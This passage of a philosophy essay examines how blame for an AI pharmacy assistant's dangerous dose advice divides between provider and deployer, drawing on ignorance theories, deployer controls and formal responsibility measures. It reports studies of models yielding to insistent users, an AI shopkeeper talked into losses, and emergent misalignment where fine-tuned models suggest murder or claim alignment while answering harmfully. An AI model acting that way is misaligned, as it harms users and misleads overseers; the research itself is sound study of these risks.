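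Zimmerman answers that a belief can make someone culpable only if it plays a role in their reasons for acting, which a belief they aren't thinking about cannot do. Rik Peels disagrees, holding that such beliefs can play that role. Someone who goes to the park because they need a break may also be going partly because they believe the park is pleasant and that their friends often go there, even if neither thought occurs to them. In a 2009 paper, Levy defends the strict view differently, arguing that it is reasonable to expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that they cannot reason explicitly from a belief they aren't thinking about.

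Levy's standard seems too demanding. Much of a pharmacist's skill is noticing a wrong dose without first reasoning about it, and customers reasonably expect this. (Levy later accepted, in a 2014 book, that beliefs need not be conscious in this way.) But the reply about background beliefs doesn't help with a manager who never believed, consciously or otherwise, that the assistant needed checking.

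### The capacity and the duty to know

Other philosophers hold that people can be to blame for wrongs they do in ignorance if they should have known better and could have. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes hours, she forgets the dog, and she finds it unconscious. Many people think she is to blame, even though she didn't act out of ill will and it wasn't wrong to leave the dog for a few minutes. Sher and Randolph Clarke reject step 1 because they conclude that blame for ignorant wrongdoing need not derive from anything earlier.

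William FitzPatrick accepts step 1 but denies that the earlier fault must be a knowing one. In his example, Mr. Potter is a powerful businessman who believes his ruthless practices are permissible. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and it came from vices such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. On this view, a manager who disliked technical detail and so never asked how the assistant had performed elsewhere could be to blame, even if he thought he was being sensible.

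Levy objects that, from his own point of view, Potter has no reason to change, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. He argues against Sher and Clarke that remembering and noticing depend partly on chance, and that nobody can reasonably expect someone to succeed by chance. It is also hard to tell who could have known. If Alessandra would rarely have remembered the dog in similar circumstances, it is doubtful that she had the capacity to remember it this time. Clarke judges this capacity by what people have managed in similar situations before, but someone may have since lost the ability, or may still have it and seldom use it because they don't care.

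These objections are weaker in the pharmacy's case than in Alessandra's. She would have had to remember something, which is hard to do on purpose, whereas a manager can schedule a test of the assistant. It's also easier to say what the pharmacy was capable of, because if it routinely has a second person check prescriptions, it knows how to check medical advice. A defender of the regress would still insist that the manager is blameworthy only if he knew he ought to run the test. But it seems odd that a manager could be excused because he was too careless to think of testing.

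### Indifference to other people

Other philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, think that blame depends on whether an act shows a lack of proper regard for other people. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows such a lack, whether or not she has ever considered that slavery might be wrong. So on their view, her moral ignorance doesn't excuse her, even if she isn't to blame for being ignorant.

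Most of these philosophers still accept factual ignorance as an excuse. A manager who sincerely believes that the assistant's answers are accurate does not show contempt for patients by offering them those answers. Angela Smith, however, argues that even failing to notice or remember something can reveal that a person doesn't care enough, as when someone forgets a close friend's birthday. On her view, it matters why the manager didn't test the medical advice. If he spent six weeks testing the payment page and no time testing the advice, we could fairly suspect that he cared more about revenue than about patients.

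Critics say this approach separates blame from what people could reasonably have been expected to do. Talbert accepts that a wrongdoer may have been unable to see why they should act differently, but still thinks it fair to blame them. This objection is serious when someone grew up among people who all shared a terrible belief. It is weaker for a pharmacy, which already knows that double doses can hurt people. The greater difficulty is that indifference is hard to prove, and a well-meaning but badly disorganised pharmacy could mislead just as many patients.

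### Knowing that one does not know

Alexander Guerrero rejects the regress for a different reason. He argues that someone can be blameworthy for acting while unsure whether the act is permissible, even if they never concluded that it was wrong and aren't to blame for being unsure. His example is a person who eats meat while knowing that they don't know whether the animal had significant moral status. He defends this view with a moral principle that people should show restraint when they are uncertain about the harm they may do.

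The principle seems to fit the manager at least as well as it fits Guerrero's meat-eater, although the manager is unsure about a fact and the meat-eater about a moral question. If the manager realises he has no idea how often the assistant will mislead patients and launches it anyway, he cannot say he was simply mistaken about the risk, because he had no estimate of it.

The principle needs some limit, since nobody knows that a new product is completely safe. The assistant may also do good, for instance by answering a worried patient at two in the morning when no pharmacist is available. But the manager's uncertainty is hard to excuse because he could remove most of it in a day or two, at little cost, before exposing anyone to the risk.

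### Three versions of the pharmacy

The manager might have behaved in one of three ways. In the first, he saw a sales demonstration and launched the assistant without testing it. In the second, his pharmacists asked the assistant 200 questions about doses, each once and politely, and found nothing wrong. In the third, he ran no tests but asked the provider how often its model agrees with false claims about medicines. The provider replied that its results were confidential, and he launched on schedule.

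| Is the manager to blame? | Never tested | Tested, and missed the fault | Asked, and the provider refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman and Rosen | Only if he skipped the test, or did some earlier thing behind it, while consciously believing it wrong | Almost certainly not | Only if he launched while consciously believing that he shouldn't |
| Background belief is enough | Yes, if he believed that such products need checking | No, unless he believed the tests were inadequate | Yes, if he believed it wrong to launch without an answer |
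| Should and could have known | Yes | Perhaps, if a competent pharmacist would have thought to insist | Yes, because he could have run his own tests |
| Indifference to others | Yes, if he didn't care enough to test | Probably not | Yes, if the answer made no difference to him |
| Guerrero | Yes, if he realised how little he knew | Only if he still had serious doubts | Yes |

On the strict view, the first manager is to blame if he worried about the patients and then suppressed the worry, but not if he never thought about them, which is a strange result. The other views avoid it in at least some cases, and on any of them a manager with ordinary knowledge of pharmacy would struggle to excuse himself.

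The second manager has a much better excuse, though not a perfect one. Anyone who has worked behind a pharmacy counter has met patients who insist that they are right, so his testers arguably should have tried insisting too. If they had done so a hundred times and the model had happened to answer correctly every time, which has about a 5% chance, he would not be blameworthy for the launch on any of these views. But with the model giving about five dangerous answers each month, a manager who still hasn't read any conversations by the spring has committed a new benighting act, which his earlier tests excuse less than they excuse the launch.

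The third manager acted responsibly by asking, but in one respect he is worse placed than the manager who never asked. He learned from the refusal that results existed and that the provider preferred not to share them, and he could no longer say that the matter hadn't occurred to him. His ignorance of the exact figure may not be his fault, but on Guerrero's view this doesn't excuse launching, because he knew he lacked the figure and went ahead.

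### When the provider causes the ignorance

A provider that withholds the figure keeps the pharmacy ignorant, roughly as someone who commits a benighting act keeps themselves ignorant. But the provider knows that the model gives in to 3% of insistent patients and that a pharmacy wants to use it, so its blame doesn't have to be traced back through any ignorance of its own. On the strict view, it is still to blame only if someone there consciously thought that keeping quiet was wrong, but on the other views it looks blameworthy.

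The pharmacy's share of the blame depends heavily on how the provider left it ignorant. If the provider lies and says that it has never known its model to agree with a false claim, a manager who believes it is like a pharmacist who trusts a forged laboratory certificate. He has a good excuse until the complaints start, and the provider bears most or all of the blame for what happens before then. If the provider openly refuses to say how often the model agrees with false claims, it at least gives the manager a reason to be wary. If he never asks and the provider never tells him, neither can convincingly blame the other's silence, because the provider knew something that any pharmacy would want to know, and the pharmacy could have discovered it with a hundred test questions.

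If the figure was confidential, the provider may have had a reason not to publish it, but could still have disclosed it to the pharmacy under a confidentiality agreement or declined to sell access for medical products.

The provider might instead forbid medical uses in its terms. A pharmacy that ignored such a term would have much less of an excuse, since the term is a warning. But a provider that knows pharmacies are using its model anyway can't rely on the term to excuse its silence. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines that take a similar approach to deciding which general-purpose systems count as high-risk. Under these guidelines, a bare disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other documents suggest that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that American software companies have sometimes left their users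 to manage risk, which works badly when the users have little practical control.

Even if the provider had disclosed the 3% figure, the pharmacy would still have needed to test the assistant. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a provider cannot anticipate every risk that arises when someone builds its model into a particular product. The pharmacy's own instructions to the model could easily raise or lower the 3%. But with the provider's figure, the manager could have estimated how many dangerous answers to expect. If he had then launched the assistant unchanged, he could not have pleaded ignorance of that kind of harm.

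## What deployers control without command of the model

A manager who knew about the 3% could still say that he had no power to change it, since only the provider can retrain the model. The argument for a gap relies on this excuse for its premise that the deployer lacks control.

The pharmacy does lack control over the model's disposition. But a disposition harms people only when they are exposed to it. A removal firm can't make a vase less fragile, yet it decides whether to wrap the vase and who carries it. In the pharmacy's case, exposure enters the calculation twice:

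dangerous answers that patients read = risky questions that reach the model × share in which it gives in × share that no check stops

That is currently 2,000 × 0.03 × 1 = 60. The pharmacy can lower the 2,000 and the 1 without the provider's help, and its instructions to the model may lower the 0.03.

An improved version of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, with a second AI agent acting as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that it did badly in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish, let a PlayStation 5 go for nothing and made a loss of more than $1,000. Users could easily talk it into bad decisions, so its performance depended heavily on who could talk to it and how much it could spend.

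### Choosing a model and instructing it

A deployer first chooses which model to use, then what standing instructions to give it. The pharmacy might write "Never tell a patient to take a double dose", a rule that matters most when a patient asks the model to break it.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts of this kind, running each test five times. In one type of test, the standing instructions forbid a word, and the user either asks the model to say it or makes an ordinary request that invites it. The models kept to their instructions 84.6% of the time on average. In 299 further tests where the user's request was compatible with the instructions, the average success rate was 96.6%.

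The choice of model made a large difference. Among the twelve models with detailed results, GPT 5.4 followed its instructions 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. A model can also do well overall but poorly on one kind of instruction, as Grok 4.20 did when it scored 92.7% overall but 68.5% on instructions to protect information. A deployer can choose only among dispositions that other companies have produced, and a provider's next update may remove the reason for choosing that provider's model.

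Wording also affected how often the model followed instructions. The researchers tested 99 conflicts at several levels of strictness. The model followed a plain instruction 78.3% of the time, and this rose to 93.2% when they added clauses telling it to ignore attempts to override the instruction. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the figure to 85.0%, but the model then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule, so it may not have broken the rule itself more often.

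McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable, but other results are consistent with theirs. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts and found that they followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user contradicted a standing instruction, the standing instruction prevailed 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Three models followed the standing instruction less often than would be expected from how they handled the same two instructions in a single user message.

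Each test in *IH-Benchmark* contains only one message from the user, but an insistent patient sends several. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models follow instructions less accurately as conversations grow, even when they have only one to follow. In *StateWise* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed 88.7% of the rules in force in its first reply and 65.3% in its eighth. Asking it to write out the current rules before each answer made it follow fewer of them. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the pharmacy can't count on the model following an instruction to the end of a long conversation.

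### Data, tools and filters

A deployer also decides what the system can read and do. Buytaert notes in *Responsibility follows control* that a model can write a database command, but whether it runs depends on the permissions people have given the system. They can also limit how often the system acts, or make its actions reversible.

Permissions are a much more reliable way to limit what a model does than instructions. When McCauley and colleagues told models not to use any of the available tools and a user then asked for something that needed one, the models complied with the ban only 53.2% of the time. A deployer that doesn't connect a tool doesn't have to rely on the model to comply. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, can't reorder a patient's tablets if it isn't connected to the ordering system.

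Supplying good data is a less dependable form of control. Even if the pharmacy supplied the official leaflet for every medicine, the model might still misreport it. In tests where the standing instructions required the model to pass on certain details from a record and the user wanted them left out, the models included those details 68.7% of the time.

Filters check what goes into the model or what comes out. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that compare the claims in an answer with a trusted reference. If the reference supports three claims out of four, the answer scores 0.75, and a filter with a threshold of 0.85 would block it. A higher threshold catches more errors but also blocks more sound answers. The deployer has to weigh these effects when setting the threshold, and Chaturvedi and colleagues want the deployer to record its reasons.

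Suppose the pharmacy's filter catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 2% of sound ones. If each of the 100,000 conversations contains one answer, then in a year the filter stops

60 × 0.9 = 54 dangerous answers

99,940 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000 sound answers

Staff reviewing the blocked answers would find about 37 false alarms for every answer that was rightly blocked, and might soon stop looking. If the pharmacy applied the same filter only to the 2,000 risky questions, it would still catch the 54, with about 39 false alarms.

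Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, which requires no access to the weights. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least two out of three are dangerous is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

Taking the majority answer would then reduce the 60 dangerous answers to about five. But the errors may not be independent. If 3% of patients phrase their claim in a way that persuades the model every time, all three answers to those patients will be wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that comparing answers cannot catch an error that the model makes confidently and consistently.

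### Review, monitoring and withdrawal

A pharmacist could approve each answer before the patient sees it. At two minutes each, reviewing 100,000 answers a year would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The reviewer may also start approving whatever the system suggests. Reed and colleagues think organisations remain responsible for preventing this through training and sensible procedures. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who should review what, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. A pharmacist who sees the answer but not the patient's claim or prescription could easily miss the mistake.

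Monitoring can't protect the first patient who gets bad advice, but it can limit how many others get the same advice. It has to continue after a successful trial, because either company may change the system. It also achieves little unless someone who reads the conversations has the authority to change the product.

Withdrawal is the most reliable of these means, since a disconnected assistant gives no answers, regardless of how its model tends to behave. But withdrawal cannot undo advice that patients have already followed, and it becomes harder as people depend more on the product. If a pharmacy closed its telephone line when it launched the assistant, switching the assistant off would leave patients with nobody to ask, so keeping the line open would preserve the pharmacy's ability to withdraw.

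### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A deployer that fine-tunes a model changes its weights, and may not need a copy of them to do so. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through its paid interface. So even a deployer that never sees the weights may have some power over the model's disposition, although it may not know what else it is changing.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset of 6,000 coding tasks, according to Nature Asia. The sample answers contained security flaws that users had not asked for, without warning them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* reports that the model suggested to someone tired of their husband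 that having him killed could be a fresh start. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of cases, compared with 0% for the original model.

The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment, so insecure code by itself didn't seem to be enough to cause it. The researchers suggested that it mattered whether the assistant's behaviour could be explained without malicious intentions.

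Later experiments used training data closer to what a pharmacy might use. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, and at higher rates than with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wrong advice in any of these fields led to broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtle errors, which a deployer is more likely to overlook in its training data, had a slightly worse effect than obvious ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open-weight model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than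 40% of the time.

The errors in these datasets were deliberate. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. A pharmacy that trained a model on its own pharmacists' replies, including a few mistaken ones, would probably run a much smaller risk.

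Susceptibility also depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, and measured how often they showed eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

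(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The Qwen model may have scored near zero because the training method reached only part of it. Each result comes from a single training run. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

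A firm could try to repair the damage with further training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

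Standing instructions can also trigger misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time with no standing instructions, but 25% of the time with standing instructions to format its answers like code. So a deployer should test a fine-tuned model with the standing instructions it will have in use. The deployer can't rely on asking the model whether something is wrong. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models produced harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

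### Whether a fine-tuner gains or loses responsibility

Fine-tuning gives a deployer more control but makes the result harder to foresee. If responsibility requires both control and knowledge, fine-tuning may seem to strengthen the first condition while weakening the second.

Fine-tuning does reduce what a deployer can foresee. The provider's 3% figure describes the model before fine-tuning, so a pharmacy that altered the weights could not rely on it even if the provider had disclosed it. Nobody who trains a model on coding examples would guess that it might recommend murder. But the deployer can foresee in general terms that training for one task may change how the model behaves in others, which gives it reason to check the data and test the new model widely. That seems to be enough foresight to blame a deployer that skips both precautions, just as we would blame a driver who refits his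 own brakes and sets off without testing them.

Whether ignorance excuses a firm depends partly on when it fine-tuned the model. In 2024, before Betley's experiment, a firm could say with some justification that nobody expected training on insecure code to have such effects. That was only a partial excuse, because researchers had shown since 2023 that fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. By late 2026, a firm that fine-tunes models for medical use would need a very good explanation for not having heard of the problem.

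So fine-tuning will usually increase the deployer's responsibility without removing the provider's. A provider that sells fine-tuning can find out more easily than most customers whether its model is more like Ministral or Qwen in this respect, and can warn them.

The law must also decide when a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties, because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to model providers and to firms further down the chain. A rule based only on the amount of extra training would be easy to apply, but it would be a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour had changed. The 6,000 examples that transformed GPT-4o's answers were a tiny amount compared with what is used to train such a model from scratch.

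### Declining to deploy

These means of control may not matter much, because a deployer can always refuse to deploy. A driver who can't repair his brakes can leave the car parked. If he knows they are failing and drives anyway, nobody will accept his lack of tools as an excuse for hitting a pedestrian, though the garage that fitted the brakes badly may share the blame.

Reed and colleagues consider a similar idea, that people might be responsible for an autonomous system because they chose to use it to carry out an activity. They object that even legal responsibility for a machine depends on foresight and precautions. The driver likewise has an excuse if the brakes fail without warning just after passing an inspection. He controls whether he exposes people to the brakes, because he could leave the car parked, but to be responsible he also needs some reason to think the brakes are dangerous.

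Without that requirement, the argument would make far too many people responsible. The electricity company could decline to supply the pharmacy, and the patient could decline to use the assistant. Both have some control over whether the conversation takes place, but neither has reason to suspect the model.

It also isn't always fair to blame someone for going ahead just because they could have refused. A bank clerk with a gun to her head can refuse to hand over the money, but we don't blame her for complying. The driver might be taking a badly injured child to hospital when no ambulance can come. He still controls the car and ought to drive slowly, but he has a good reason to drive it.

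Some deployers could argue that they depend on their suppliers. A hospital whose records system comes with a built-in assistant may be unable to reject the assistant without replacing the whole system, which could take years and endanger patients. Changing supplier also won't help much if every available model gives in to insistent users.

Dependence on this scale can make it unreasonable to expect a deployer to refuse, but it doesn't necessarily remove the deployer's control. On Fischer's account, someone can guide an action without having had an alternative, so a hospital that turned the assistant on for its own reasons might still have controlled that decision. Those who think control requires real alternatives will find the hospital's excuse stronger. Even then, the hospital may be able to turn off some functions or stop the assistant from answering questions about doses.

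The plea is weaker for a firm adding an optional product. McCauley and colleagues describe in detail twelve models from ten companies, and these differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. Switching costs money, and a firm that refuses to use any of them may lose customers to its competitors. But we expect a haulier to keep a lorry off the road when it fails inspection, even though he loses work too.

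### What the pharmacy could have done

The pharmacy had several options between launching the assistant unchanged and not launching it. In the table, the instruction prevents 85% of dangerous answers, a figure loosely based on the average in *IH-Benchmark*. The software that sends questions about missed doses to a pharmacist fails to detect 5% of them.

| What the pharmacy does | Dangerous answers expected in a year |
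|---|---|
| Launches the assistant unchanged | 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 |
| Adds an instruction about double doses | 60 × 0.15 = 9 |
| Sends questions about missed doses to a pharmacist | 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 3 |
| Does both | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Does not launch | 0 |

Retraining that reduced the model's rate of dangerous answers from 3% to 1% would have left 20 of them. On these figures, the pharmacy could do more by changing which questions reach the model than the provider could by changing the model. The figures are optimistic in places, because the questions the software overlooks may have unusual wording that also confuses the model, and pharmacists sometimes give wrong advice themselves.

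Refusing to launch might not have been the safest choice, despite the zero in the last row. If the pharmacy had no other way of answering patients at night, and 5% of the 2,000 guessed wrongly and doubled their dose, there would be 100 wrong doses a year. An assistant that gave 60 dangerous answers could then be safer than no assistant, if patients used it instead of guessing. This would justify having some service, but not letting the assistant handle missed doses alone if a pharmacist could do it. At two minutes each, all 2,000 questions would take a pharmacist about 67 hours a year, so the manager would struggle to show that he had no reasonable alternative.

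## Degrees of responsibility: a formal test of provider and deployer

If responsibility comes in degrees, both companies in the pharmacy case could be partly responsible for the dangerous answers, and the question becomes how responsible each is.

This is hard to assess without a way of measuring degrees, and the best-known accounts of responsibility don't provide one. Vallentyne, in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complains that even Fischer and Ravizza don't deal systematically with partial responsibility for an outcome. Others have since stated the conditions precisely enough to use in calculations.

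### Two definitions

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) defines a person as responsible for an outcome if and only if they chose their conduct autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The causal part uses the NESS test, which comes from legal theory. Under this test, a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set, meaning that it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two could have managed it. No particular walker's help was needed, but each walker is a cause, because each belongs to a pair that was enough to lift the trunk, and the other member of the pair could not have lifted it alone.

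For the opportunity to do otherwise, they define the avoidance potential of a course of action s with respect to an outcome o:

ρ(s, o) = the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which someone who does s is not a cause of o

A combination of the others' actions is feasible if they might rationally choose it. A person who caused an outcome o is responsible for it if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. For example, a sniper who shoots a victim at the same moment as a second sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting.

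In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) translates this definition into probabilities and proposes a rival definition. In both, a is the agent's action, a′ is an alternative action and o is the outcome. P(o | a) is the probability the agent would have given, before acting, to o happening if they did a. P(a causes o) is the probability they would have given to a causing o if they did a.

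On Braham and van Hees's definition, as Beckers restates it, the agent is responsible for o if:

- a was a direct NESS cause of o, and
- for some a′, P(a causes o) > P(a′ causes o).

On Beckers's own definition, the agent is responsible for o if:

- a was a counterfactual NESS cause of o, and
- for some a′, either P(o | a) > P(o | a′), or these are equal and P(a causes o) > P(a′ causes o).

A direct cause produces the outcome without intermediate steps. A counterfactual NESS cause may work through a chain of steps, but there must be an alternative that would not have led to the outcome through the same chain or part of it. Beckers assumes that the agent controls the act, so the control condition further requires only that such an alternative exists.

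### Where the definitions disagree

In Beckers's main example, two switches control a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works when only the first switch is on, another when only the second is on, and the third whenever the first is on. An assassin at the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first. He turns on his own, his colleague does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

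| The assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the second switch | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leaves it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, since otherwise the third detonator sets off the bomb without him. If he leaves it off and his colleague turns on the first switch, his choice counts as a cause because it allows the first detonator to work. Turning his switch on was therefore less likely to cause the explosion than leaving it off, so he is not responsible on Braham and van Hees's definition. He is responsible on Beckers's definition, because turning it on raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

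Beckers's verdict is clearly better. He shows that the two definitions conflict under all three theories of causation he compares, although they might agree in this case if leaving a switch alone doesn't count as causing an explosion that would have happened anyway.

Looking only at the probability of the outcome can also leave nobody responsible. With a reliable firing squad, the prisoner would have died whether or not any one member fired, so no member raised the probability of his death. Beckers includes the clause about equal probabilities to avoid this result. The clause also rules out the provider's excuse that the pharmacy would otherwise have bought an equally faulty model elsewhere.

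The definitions also treat backup plans differently. In Frankfurt's example, Black plans to interfere only if Jones hesitates. Beckers points out that Black counts as a cause on Braham and van Hees's account, even though he never acts, because his plan was enough to guarantee the outcome. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that their test has problems with conditional plans and recommend applying it to the moves people actually make, in sequence. Without that correction, a company whose faulty model the pharmacy kept in reserve could count as a cause of another model's answers.

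Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, note that Braham and van Hees allow uncertainty only about what other agents will do, so the outcome is fixed once everyone has chosen. This assumption doesn't fit a language model that picks its words partly at random, or a pharmacy that doesn't know how its supplier's product behaves. Beckers's version can include both, because the agent's probabilities can cover chance events and unknown facts.

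### Applying the definitions to the pharmacy

Suppose the provider could halve the model's 3% failure rate by retraining it, and the deployer could have a pharmacist review the answers to risky questions, which would catch 90% of the dangerous ones. Neither company acts, and a patient receives a dangerous answer that either measure would have stopped.

Both companies caused this answer. The unimproved model, the lack of review, the patient's question and the random choice of words were together enough to produce it. If either company had acted, the other factors would not have been enough. The provider knew that retraining would make such answers less likely. The pharmacy believed the same about review, unless it was certain that the model never gave such answers. So both companies are responsible under both definitions, even though neither knew the other's figure.

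This result is rather easy to reach. A manager who thought the chance of a dangerous answer was one in a billion would also meet the epistemic condition, since review would have reduced that chance further. And any company could have made harm from its product less likely by not selling it. Braham and van Hees limit this by requiring the alternative to be reasonable, which would excuse the bank clerk held at gunpoint. Beckers's 2023 definition has no such requirement. He treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame and leaves the question of how burdensome the alternatives are to a later theory of blame.

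Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility:

d = [P(o | a) − P(o | a″)] + α × [P(a causes o) − P(a″ causes o)]

Here a″ is the action that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one least likely to cause it. The number α determines how much being a cause matters in addition to raising the probability, and Beckers doesn't fix its value. A negative second difference counts as zero, and d is zero for anyone who isn't responsible.

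Taken literally, the formula gives the two companies the same score. The action that makes dangerous answers least likely is not selling the model, for the provider, and not launching the assistant, for the pharmacy. Both would reduce the 3% to zero. To distinguish the companies, one has to restrict the alternatives to reasonable ones, as Braham and van Hees do. If these are retraining and review, and each company knows the 3% and expects the other to do nothing, the first difference for each risky question is

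provider: 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015

pharmacy: 0.03 − 0.003 = 0.027

If neither measure ever creates a new dangerous answer, the second difference equals the first for each company. The pharmacy's score is then 1.8 times the provider's, whatever the value of α.

Each score is for a single question, and one can add the scores up over the year. Scoring the chance of at least one dangerous answer in the year would be misleading, as it was for the provider with ten million conversations, because review would barely lower that chance.

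### Sharing out the prevented answers

With 2,000 risky questions a year, the expected numbers of dangerous answers are:

| | No review | Pharmacist review |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 60 | 6 |
| Retraining | 30 | 3 |

The value of retraining depends on whether the pharmacy reviews the answers. Without review, retraining prevents 30 dangerous answers, but with review it prevents only three. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the parties could act:

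| | Provider's measure prevents | Pharmacy's measure prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Provider acts first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 3 = 27 |
| Pharmacy acts first | 6 − 3 = 3 | 60 − 6 = 54 |
| Average | 16.5 | 40.5 |

The averages add up to 57, the number of dangerous answers that the two measures prevent together. One can also get them by sorting the original 60. If the measures work independently, retraining alone would stop three, only review would stop 27, either would stop another 27, and neither would stop the last three. The Shapley value gives each company the answers that only it could have stopped, plus half of the 27 that either could have:

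provider: 3 + 27/2 = 16.5

pharmacy: 27 + 27/2 = 40.5

That makes 29% for the provider and 71% for the pharmacy, but these percentages are less meaningful than they look. A provider normally trains its model before a customer launches a product, and if we used only that order, the companies would be nearly equal, with 30 dangerous answers prevented by the provider and 27 by the pharmacy. Retraining would also help the provider's other customers. If ten similar pharmacies used the model without review, retraining would prevent 300 dangerous answers, while one pharmacy's review would still prevent 54. So the provider's smaller share of the harm at this pharmacy doesn't mean it had less reason to act.

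### What ignorance does to the score

These calculations assume that both companies know the 3%. Suppose instead that the pharmacy thought the model failed in only 0.1% of risky questions. It then expected

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 dangerous answers a year

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 that review would stop

Review would actually have stopped 54. For each question, the first part of the pharmacy's score falls by a factor of 30, from 0.027 to 0.0009, although the patients receive the same answers.

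Theories of this kind lower the score for ignorance by design. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given their beliefs. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may have the highest possible degree of responsibility for the death but deserve much less blame, depending on what he believed about the treatment.

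This seems right for a doctor who relied on good evidence. But two pharmacy managers could both believe the 0.1% figure, one because an independent laboratory measured it incorrectly and the other because a salesman mentioned it over lunch. They would get the same score because the formula takes their belief as given, so the second manager would benefit from his own carelessness. Anyone using the score first has to decide separately whether he is to blame for his false belief.

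One solution is to replace the agent's actual beliefs with those a reasonable person would have had. Beckers listed models of reasonable agents as future work in an earlier talk, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (2019). A reasonable manager would have ordered tests of the assistant with insistent patients, and 100 attempts would have revealed about three failures. On that estimate, review would prevent about 54 dangerous answers, so the careless manager's score would return to its earlier level. But 100 attempts can easily produce one failure or six, so there is no single figure that a reasonable manager would have believed.

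The agent's actual beliefs should still count. If a manager thought the model failed 30% of the time, he would expect 600 dangerous answers and know that review could stop 540. Launching without review would show a shocking disregard for his patients, even though the real danger was much smaller. Blame seems to depend on both his actual belief, which shows how he was prepared to treat people, and the reasonable belief, which shows what he should have noticed, and one number can't represent both.

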